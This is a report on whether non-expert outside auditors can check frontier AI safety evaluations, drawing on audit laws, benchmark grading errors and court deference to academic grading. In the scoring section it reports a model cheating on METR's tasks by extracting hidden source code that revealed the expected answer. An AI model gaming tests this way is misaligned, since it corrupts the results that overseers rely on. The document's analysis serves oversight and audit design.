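# How far outside auditors without technical expertise can review AI safety evaluation results

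## Who audits frontier AI safety results, and what the job requires

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. American state laws instead use computing power, with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop these models and test them for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Safety evaluations include these tests, as well as tests of whether a model behaves dangerously without being asked to and whether its safeguards work.

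An audit is a review of this work by someone outside the company. Brundage and colleagues say it involves checking whether the developer's safety and security claims are true and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards, both with deep access to non-public information. Demand for audits rose in 2026, after AI agents attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the heads of leading AI companies then committed to third-party evaluation, and nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for it. It is less clear who will do the work, and many of the bodies that could take it on cannot judge for themselves whether a test was well designed or its answers correctly graded.

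### One test, from question to conclusion

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could coach an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus. It hires virologists to write a hundred questions about problems that arise in lab experiments, each with a rubric listing the criteria a good answer must meet. A grader, who may be a person or another AI model, checks each of the model's answers against the rubric and marks it pass or fail. In its published safety policy, the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores at or above a threshold of 70. The model scores 62, and the developer announces that it needs no extra safeguards.

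An outside auditor with access to the logs can count the answers, add up the passes, confirm that the figure of 70 was in the policy before the test began, and check that the developer released the same model it tested. This kind of record check compares the reported result with logs, data and written procedures, and it requires care but no knowledge of biology.

It does not show that 62 is the right score. If a virologist reread the 38 failed answers and found nine of them correct, the score would be 71 and the developer's policy would require the safeguards. An auditor who cannot reassess those answers has to find someone who can, or defer to the grader by accepting the marks without judging independently whether they are right.

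The score could also be too low for reasons unrelated to virology. Perhaps the model had one attempt at each question and no search tool, while a determined user would have many attempts and internet access. Testers call the effort to draw out a model's full ability elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. The questions may also be a poor proxy for the danger, because a model that troubleshoots badly might still be a great help with planning and purchasing. That would be a failure of validity, the degree to which a test measures what its conclusion claims. The evaluation design is the choice of tasks, conditions, graders, scoring rules and threshold, and a reader who cannot assess it can learn very little from a score of 62.

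### Three kinds of knowledge

Reviewing the virus test properly takes knowledge of auditing, AI model testing and virology. An auditor knows how to trace a figure to its source, sample records, stay independent of the client and word a conclusion so that readers know how far to rely on it. Someone who knows how to test AI models can tell whether the elicitation was strong enough and whether an AI grader is reliable. Only a subject-matter expert, in this case a virologist, can judge whether the nine answers were sound.

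Most of the rules described below use only the term "technical expertise", which doesn't separate the last two. A person can easily have one without the other. A virologist may not know how much a model's score changes when it gets ten attempts instead of one, and an engineer who knows that precisely may be unable to tell a working laboratory protocol from one that only looks plausible. Virology is also just one of several subjects involved. In an essay of June 2026 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes at length, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for qualified third parties to test large models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research itself. Few organisations would have real experts in all four.

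The table gives the usual pattern for four sorts of auditor. Individual firms and offices will differ from it.

| Possible auditor | Auditing | Testing AI models | The subject tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | Strong | Usually weak | Usually absent |
| Product certifier | Strong where a written standard exists | Usually weak | Limited to the products it certifies |
| AI evaluator working outside its field | Often informal | Strong | Weak |
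| Public official | Varies by office | Usually weak | Usually weak |

The first and third rows match what lawyers are telling their clients. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors and compliance consultants may lack AI safety expertise, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the necessary independence. A product certifier has a somewhat different difficulty. It tests an electrical appliance against a published standard that fixes both the procedure and the pass mark, but nobody has yet agreed on such a standard for much of frontier AI testing.

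An AI evaluator working outside its field is the easiest non-expert auditor to overlook, because it is an expert in another area. A group with a strong record of testing models for hacking ability is still a non-expert, like the accounting firm, when it judges whether those nine virology answers were right.

Public officials are more likely to read audits than to carry them out. Brundage and colleagues argue for a private auditing industry partly because it would avoid relying entirely on governments for technical expertise and speed. An official may still have to use a redacted report about a test in an unfamiliar science to decide whether a developer has broken the law.

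### Illinois: an audit of compliance

Illinois is the first American state to require an outside audit of AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed as SB 315 and signed in July 2026, requires audits of frontier model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which *Public Act 104-0538* defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. From January 1, 2028, these developers must also hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the Act.

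The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", but two law firms' summaries differ on what this includes. Latham & Watkins say it includes experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the firm Skadden, list the technical expertise as something the auditor itself must have. If Latham & Watkins are right, an accounting firm with a record of hiring frontier-safety experts could qualify without being expert itself. Their account is more specific, and Skadden's may be a shortened version of the same clause. Both summaries refer to expertise in the safety of frontier models, and neither mentions virology or any other subject that a test might cover.

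On its face, the audit does not cover whether results are correct. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of the developer's compliance with the Act and an assessment of its internal controls for compliance, both done under generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Internal controls are a company's arrangements for making sure it does what it is supposed to do, such as giving a named senior person the authority to hold back a release. In the virus example, an Illinois auditor would ask whether the framework contained a threshold, whether the developer published a summary of its risk assessment before release, and whether anyone had the power to act on a bad score. The auditor's report would not have to address whether a score of 62 should have been 71.

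The boundary is not firm, because the developer has to comply with its framework, and a framework can contain promises about quality. If it promises grading by qualified experts, or testing that draws out the model's full ability, a compliance auditor has to judge to some extent whether the graders were qualified and the testing was adequate. A developer that promises only to "conduct appropriate evaluations" would face a much easier audit. The amount of expert judgment an Illinois audit needs will therefore depend partly on how specific the developer chose to be, which gives developers an incentive to write vague frameworks.

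Latham & Watkins report that other provisions give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may forbid note-taking and copying and may require the review to take place on its premises. If it does, an auditor who wants a virologist's opinion on some answers would have to bring the virologist on site under the same restrictions. The audit report must list the people who took part, their conflicts of interest, the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed, so a reader of the full version could at least see whether anyone on the team knew the subject. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment must not depend on the findings.

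Nobody has yet done an audit of this kind under the Act. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist". Developers have until 2028 to find such a profession or encourage one to form.

### California: rules for auditors, no duty to hire one

Two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 regulate auditors, but neither requires a developer to use an auditor.

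AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registration mostly requires disclosure. The auditor files its certifications, a short description of its services, the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or valid. The state does not assess competence at this stage and must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. Once registered, an auditor must assign people who collectively have the knowledge the audit needs, "including any specialized expertise necessary for the subject matter and scope of the audit". This requirement links expertise to the subject being tested more closely than the summaries of the Illinois rule do. Because it applies to the team collectively, the lead auditor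 can still be a non-expert.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its competence and independence rules if they follow their profession's existing standards, which already cover using outside specialists' work. The audit report must describe what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access, although licensed accountants can also satisfy the reporting rules by following professional standards.

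SB 813 creates a higher, optional tier of auditor, the independent verification organization. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), reserves the title for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in identifying the metrics and methods behind that assessment, so the requirement covers evaluation design. A state agency will write the criteria and must consider whether an applicant employs "or otherwise" engages people with sufficient technical expertise, so contracting for the knowledge is again an option. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organization when there is reasonable doubt about its competence. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the developer can tell the court that it was audited under a standard identified through the law, which will be relevant but not conclusive.

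Both laws define a covered audit as one of "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an earlier version of that bill covered audits of whether an AI system met minimum requirements of safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Legislators replaced this with the language about controls shortly before passage. The change shifted the audit's focus from the model to the company, which a non-expert auditor has a better chance of assessing.

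Newsom's executive order of September 18 brought forward some of the deadlines by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), and asked a group of experts for stronger measures. The resulting state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on November 18, and its proposals all need new legislation. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The news site CalMatters adds that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked sufficient independence or technical expertise. The state would also consider assigning auditors to developers itself.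 A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies.

At the federal level, President Trump signed the voluntary White House accord of September 29, 2026, with six technology companies. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

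So as of late November 2026, no American developer is yet required by statute to undergo an outside audit. The table's new dates for California's agency come from Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

| Instrument | Standing | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audit mandatory for large developers | Act takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
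| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration mandatory for auditors | Key registry work due December 1, 2027; ban on unregistered audits from January 1, 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; designation and audits voluntary | Criteria for organisations due May 1, 2027 |
| California's November report | Proposal | None until legislators act |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Signed September 29, 2026 |

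### How much confidence an audit can give

Two audits of the same developer can deserve very different degrees of trust. Auditors call the confidence that a stated conclusion gives its readers "assurance", and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much assurance an audit provides.

At level 1 the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. The paper describes this as the peak of current practice and recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI generally. Its near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art is level 2, where the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risk more widely across the organisation. At levels 3 and 4 the auditor takes still less on trust, and at level 4 could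 rule out materially significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so every audit currently depends partly on the developer's good faith.

These levels describe what auditors see, how widely they look and how much they take on trust, not whether they can understand the evidence. Full logs of the virus test would not help an accountant to mark the nine doubtful answers, and moving from level 1 to level 2 adds assurance about those answers only if someone on the team can read them. The paper sets a separate requirement for expertise. Auditors should have deep expertise across AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, protect the validity of evaluations, and be able to define their own metrics and criteria where the developer's choices are poor. This is far more than a compliance audit of the Illinois kind requires. Several of the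 paper's many authors work for organisations that might do such audits, including METR and the product certifier UL Solutions, and have some interest in a demanding and well-paid profession. Even so, the virus example suggests they are right that auditors need this expertise.

Under the paper's proposals, an auditing body does not need to hold all this knowledge itself. It could subcontract the parts it cannot judge to specialists, or join a consortium in which several organisations share the audit. The paper also proposes an accreditation programme with tiered certificates and endorsements for particular specialties. From the endorsements, a developer or official could see that an auditor was qualified in computer security but not in biology, which a single licence for "technical expertise" would not show.

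## Where expert judgment enters an evaluation result

In the imagined virus test, the developer went from a question about danger to an announcement about safeguards in seven steps, each involving choices: stating the risk claim, choosing the tasks, eliciting the model's ability, grading the answers, turning grades into a score, comparing the score with a threshold, and drawing a conclusion. An error at any step can change the outcome, and some errors are much easier for outsiders to see than others.

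*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a real trial of a question close to the imagined one. In it, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to carry out the kind of work that goes into building a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

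Several of the other cases below come from general tests of coding, mathematics and puzzle-solving. These are not safety evaluations, but the organisations that run them have publicly documented their errors, and a safety evaluation can fail in the same ways.

### The risk claim

A risk claim covers who might cause harm, by what route, and with what help from the model. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps a novice, working alone, through the laboratory steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They admitted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and they warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk.

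The trial provides no evidence about what a trained biologist could do with the same AI models. Someone needs knowledge of biology and of how attackers operate to decide whether trained biologists or people like the trial's participants are the bigger worry, and which part of the work usually stops them.

Somebody has to write the claim down in a protocol or a safety policy, so a non-expert can compare that wording with the final announcement and notice if "novices" has become "people". But there is no such record of a danger that the developer never thought of.

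### The choice of tasks

Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so they choose substitute tasks. Hong and colleagues set five: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence. The virus was harmless, and the DNA work was simpler than it would be in practice. Only a virologist could judge how far success at these tasks indicates an ability to make a dangerous virus.

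The trial grew out of doubts about which tasks to test. AI models had been beating experts on written biology tests, but a written test can't show whether a beginner will keep cells alive in a dish. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that written tests may overstate how much a beginner gains from AI.

A task can also be easier than its designers intended. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that no model had solved until GPT-5.4 Pro did, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The score shows only that the answer was correct, so it takes a mathematician to see that the model avoided the hard part.

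Non-experts can more easily check whether problems have leaked. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has many of the solutions, but Epoch AI withholds others. In the three lower tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the comparison gives no good evidence of a leak. Anyone who had the two lists of problems and knew some statistics could have made this comparison.

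### Elicitation

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores, which come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see and remember.

In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, and the second as a measure of what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none",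 Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard one.

OpenAI had already traced the cause in July 2026, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The result puzzled staff because the model had done well at other games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how they looked through its attempts and found that the standard harness was discarding the model's private reasoning after every move. The model therefore had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

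An auditor who checked the 7.8% against the logs would have confirmed it, because it was an accurate count under the published settings. Only someone who knew how OpenAI trains its models to work, and who noticed that the score was odd compared with the models' other results, would have suspected a problem. OpenAI also had a strong reason to investigate, since the low score made its product look weak. A developer testing for dangerous abilities has an incentive not to investigate a low score, because that score may let it avoid paying for extra safeguards.

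Elicitation leaves a trace in the recorded settings, so a non-expert can at least check that two results came from the same set-up before comparing them. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage.

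Deciding which figure an auditor should care about is harder. The higher figure seems more relevant to safety, because a person intent on misuse would pick whatever set-up works best. The biology trial raises a similar doubt, because more skilled users might have got more out of the models. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. However, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

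### Grading

Like the nine doubtful answers in the virus test, a grading error can sit inside a complete and consistent set of records.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A program grades the model's code by running hidden tests, all of which the code must pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these 138 problems.

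In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and enforced a detail that the task didn't require. One set of tests checked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for work that wasn't in the description. One problem came from a software update that fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

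The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for the model. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set of 500. OpenAI also found errors that raised scores. Every model it checked, including one each from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory.

A non-expert would probably have missed the narrow tests. The log for the "get_annotation" problem contains an import error, which looks like an ordinary mistake by the model. The three-bug problem is easier to spot, because a patient reader could notice that the original update lists three issue numbers and the description covers only one. A programmer would still have to confirm that this affected the scores.

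Evidence of careful preparation would not have helped much either. Three experts independently reviewed every problem when OpenAI put the set together in 2024. After the audit, OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-bench Pro, and later found serious flaws in about 30% of the 731 tasks in its public part, according to the site NeuronFeed.

Expert mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems and other experts reviewed them, but Epoch AI then ordered second reviews of a random sample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In a later analysis, Epoch AI assumed an error rate of 10% and called that conservative. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, though mathematicians still had to check them.

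The final count was higher, at 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old version had therefore understated what the models could do. In a safety evaluation, understating is the dangerous kind of error, because a faulty answer key could keep a model below a threshold it should have crossed.

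A non-expert auditor reviewing FrontierMath before the correction would have found qualified authors, peer review and a measured error rate of 5%. All three were genuine, and the auditor would have had no good reason to doubt the scores.

Human grading has its own difficulties. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade AI-written proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair. Some proofs were right at the edge of this "somewhat murky threshold", which left the final scores slightly uncertain. Measures of agreement between graders can reveal such doubts, but they can't show which grader is right.

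Software can check some kinds of mathematics, but somebody still has to judge whether it is checking the right problem. For a newer set of 68 problems, Epoch AI uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify a proof. The result is reliable only if the Lean version of a problem matches the original. AI systems wrote 18 of these versions, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

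### Scoring

Even when everyone agrees on what happened in each attempt, the score depends on the rule for combining them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy to do better. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it treated these attempts.

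| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting a stolen answer as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to work the answer out, while counting it as a pass credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR without data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement.

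METR itself found the cheating and published all three figures, so any reader can see that the result depends on the scoring rule. If it had published only the 11.3-hour figure, a non-expert could still have asked what the scoring rule was and what the result would be under a different one. But finding the cheating required people who could recognise an exploit in code.

The scoring in the biology trial also changed. Originally, participants succeeded at virus production if their sample contained at least 100 billion copies of the virus's genetic material per millilitre. After the study ended, Hong and colleagues lowered this to 20 billion because they could supply only small volumes of an ingredient. They did this before they knew which samples came from the AI group. An auditor can confirm the date and see that the team could not have chosen the new level to favour one group, but a virologist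 would have to judge whether 20 billion is reasonable.

### Comparison with a threshold

Comparing 62 with 70 takes only arithmetic, but Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are written descriptions, which are much harder to compare with a result. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It has since treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model too, with the same protections against misuse.

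No single score determines whether a model reaches the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic's staff weigh the evidence and decide, and the decision can be close. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, while stating that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A non-expert can see from these statements that Mythos 5 was near the threshold, but judging whether the uplift finding should have changed the classification takes someone who knows how people develop chemical or biological weapons.

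The wording of the threshold can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to refer to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet. Any careful reader could compare the versions and ask for an explanation, but a specialist would have to judge whether a real model could meet the old description and miss the new one.

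Critics object to relying on overall judgment after a model has done well on the tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, argues that if a model passes every test for an ability, the developer should either presume the model has it or admit that better tests were needed. The biology trial partly supports developers who rely on judgment, since models with excellent written scores produced no clear gain in the laboratory. But a developer that sets its test results aside needs other evidence, and an outsider needs even more expertise to assess that evidence than to read a score.

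### The conclusion

The main result of the biology trial is based on the nine people who completed the core sequence, four of the 77 participants in the AI group and five of the 76 in the internet group. Dividing the first group's success rate by the second's gives a risk ratio of 0.79, which on its face means that people with AI did slightly worse.

With so few successes, chance could easily have produced that gap. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. AI could therefore have done anything from cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. The trial is strong evidence against a fivefold or tenfold effect from these models in these conditions, but it does not rule out a doubling.

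Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were much lower. They calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it would probably have missed a doubling.

Other results point towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. In an analysis planned after the fact, the team pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval and the earlier one measure different things, and their upper limits match by coincidence.

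A developer that cited this trial as proof that AI doesn't help novices would be overstating the result. A non-expert who knows basic statistics but no virology could catch this, because Hong and colleagues report the interval and state that the trial was too small given the success rates observed. A reviewer would need to know more about AI to judge how far a result from mid-2025 models applies to the much stronger ones that have followed.

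METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, even though it trusted none of its own three estimates. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. A non-expert can see from METR's write-up that the conclusion rests partly on OpenAI's own data, and that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, and it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. Judging whether the substitute evidence was good enough requires expertise in AI testing.

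### Which errors a non-expert can see

The table starts with the errors a non-expert is most likely to notice. It is for auditors who can see the full record, including settings and scoring rules.

| Step | Visibility to a non-expert | What a non-expert can notice | What takes an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Mostly visible | A claim that goes beyond the reported interval or the people tested | Whether other evidence makes up for a weak result |
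| Comparison with a threshold | Visible for a number, mostly hidden for a description | Wrong arithmetic; wording that changed | Whether a model fits a written description of a dangerous ability |
| Scoring | Partly visible | A rule that is missing or changed late; a result that depends on the rule | Which rule is right; cheating in the logs |
| Elicitation | Partly visible | Different set-ups behind two compared scores | Whether the model could have done much better |
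| Risk claim | Partly visible | A mismatch between the claim and the conclusion | A danger that the claim leaves out |
| Choice of tasks | Mostly hidden | A gap between scores on leaked and unseen tasks | Whether the tasks represent the danger; shortcuts |
| Grading | Mostly hidden | Missing marks or missing reviews | Wrong answer keys, faulty tests and misjudged answers |

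## Why courts defer to expert graders

For more than a century, students have sued over failed exams and dismissals, and judges have had to rule on grading they cannot assess themselves. Much like a non-expert auditor, a judge is practised at weighing evidence and checking procedure but cannot tell whether an answer about pharmacology deserved a pass. American courts nearly always defer to the teachers. The courts' reasons suit a university, but several depend on facts that aren't true of a company grading its own product.

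### What a judge can decide about a grade

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Board of Curators of the University of Missouri v. Horowitz* (1978). A medical student did well in written work, but her teachers found her work with patients inadequate. A council of faculty and students recommended that she not graduate on time. She appealed, and the school arranged for seven practising physicians to examine her separately. Two thought she should graduate on schedule, three wanted to keep her on probation, and two thought the school should drop her at once. After further poor reports, the school dismissed her. She sued, and an appeals court held that the school should have given her a hearing.

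The Supreme Court disagreed. When a school punishes misconduct, a hearing helps to establish what happened, for example whether a student attacked a police officer. But deciding that someone lacks the ability to be a doctor, like choosing a grade, "requires an expert evaluation of cumulative information", and the Court thought courtroom procedures poorly suited to that. It added that judges are "particularly ill-equipped to evaluate academic performance".

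Justice Powell drew a finer distinction in a separate opinion. Even a grade rests partly on plain facts, such as which answers the student gave, but experts set the standard and judge whether those answers meet it. The same distinction applies to the virus test, where the logs show what the model answered but not what mark it deserved.

The trial judge thought the school had done more than the constitution required to make sure its grading was correct, because seven physicians had assessed the student. He needed no medical knowledge to see that outsiders had examined her and that five of the seven opposed her graduating on time. But the physicians made three different recommendations about the same student, which shows how far competent graders can differ.

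Some of the justices would have protected students more. Justice White thought a dismissed student should at least hear the reasons and have a chance to reply. Justice Marshall rejected the idea that calling a dismissal "academic" should determine what procedure the student gets. Both accepted that this student had received enough procedural protection. A law review comment, *Academic Dismissal of State Medical Student Does Not Require Formal Hearing*, criticised the Court for obscuring how much protection schools owe their students.

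### The Ewing test

*Horowitz* was mainly about procedure. The U.S. Supreme Court later set a test for reviewing the substance of an academic decision in *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985).

Scott Ewing was on a six-year course that combined undergraduate and medical degrees. To enter the last two years he had to pass a national written exam. He scored 235 when the pass mark was 345, the lowest result in the short history of the course. The nine members of the review board who were present voted unanimously to drop him. They met again to hear his explanation and voted the same way.

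Ewing had a strong statistical argument. When 32 students on the university's standard medical course failed this exam, it let all of them retake it. Ten of them had a third attempt and one had a fourth. Seven others on Ewing's course had also retaken it, and he was the only student ever refused. A school pamphlet also stated that students who failed would get a second exam.

The Court ruled unanimously against Ewing. It held that judges may override a genuinely academic decision only if it is "such a substantial departure from accepted academic norms" that the person or committee responsible cannot actually have exercised professional judgment. The board had carefully considered Ewing's whole record, including his low grades and seven incomplete courses.

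The Court conceded that the board may have been unwise to refuse Ewing a second chance, and that a retake might have shown that the board had misjudged him. A professional's decision passes the Ewing test if it is the kind of judgment that professionals make, so an honest and careful mistake passes.

The Court would not assume from the statistics that the students who got a second chance were "similarly situated" to Ewing, because the board could weigh the nature and seriousness of each student's failings, which the raw figures did not capture. An auditor of the virus test could face a similar problem if the grader failed an answer from the new model but had passed a very similar one from an older model. The grader may reply that the two answers differ in a way that matters to a virologist. A non-expert auditor would have found a real inconsistency but couldn't tell whether the reply justified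 it.

### Disputed marks and alleged ill will

The student in *Susan M. v. New York Law School* (1990), a New York Court of Appeals case, disputed the grade itself, whereas Ewing had accepted his exam score and disputed only its consequences. The school had dismissed her for low grades. By her account, her corporate law professor gave her no credit for an essay worth 30% of the exam because she had analysed the problem under both Delaware and New York law, when the question called only for Delaware law. She said the professor had told her that her Delaware analysis was correct and would have earned full credit on its own. The school replied that the grade reflected the overall quality of her answer.

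A lower appeals court had told the school to reconsider whether the grade was rational, but the Court of Appeals would not allow that. It held that courts cannot review a genuine evaluation of a student's work unless the student shows bad faith, arbitrariness, irrationality or a breach of the constitution or a statute. This student's complaints instead went "to the heart of the professor's substantive evaluation". The judges feared suits by "countless unsuccessful students". They also reasoned that a diploma certifies to society that its holder has the knowledge a profession requires, and that reopening grades in court would damage the diploma's credibility. The student had also alleged that the school dismissed her in retaliation for complaining about her professors, but the judges found no merit in her other arguments.

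In an earlier case, the New York Court of Appeals (1982) accepted an exam question with two possible correct answers as a way to test a student's judgment. It left open whether courts could review such a question at all. New York State courts were still applying the *Susan M.* rule to a disputed grade and dismissal in 2023.

The virus test could easily produce a dispute like the one over the Delaware essay. Suppose the model describes a laboratory method that works, then adds a second one that nobody asked for, and the grader gives no credit. The grader might have a good reason, since a novice could follow the wrong method, or might be failing a dangerous answer over a trivial fault. The New York rule leaves the decision about credit to the grader.

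A student who alleges ill will has a better chance in principle, but the District of Columbia Court of Appeals' *William W. Alden v. Georgetown University* (1999) shows how little the allegation may help. Jeffrey Drood, a doctor who supervised Alden on a hospital placement, wrote a scathing evaluation of him. Drood wrongly believed that Alden had taken three days off without permission, and a friend who had supervised Alden earlier had told Drood that Alden performed poorly. Two other supervisors would have recommended a high pass. Alden said Drood later called the evaluation unfair and promised to change it. Drood testified that he had said so only to end the conversation.

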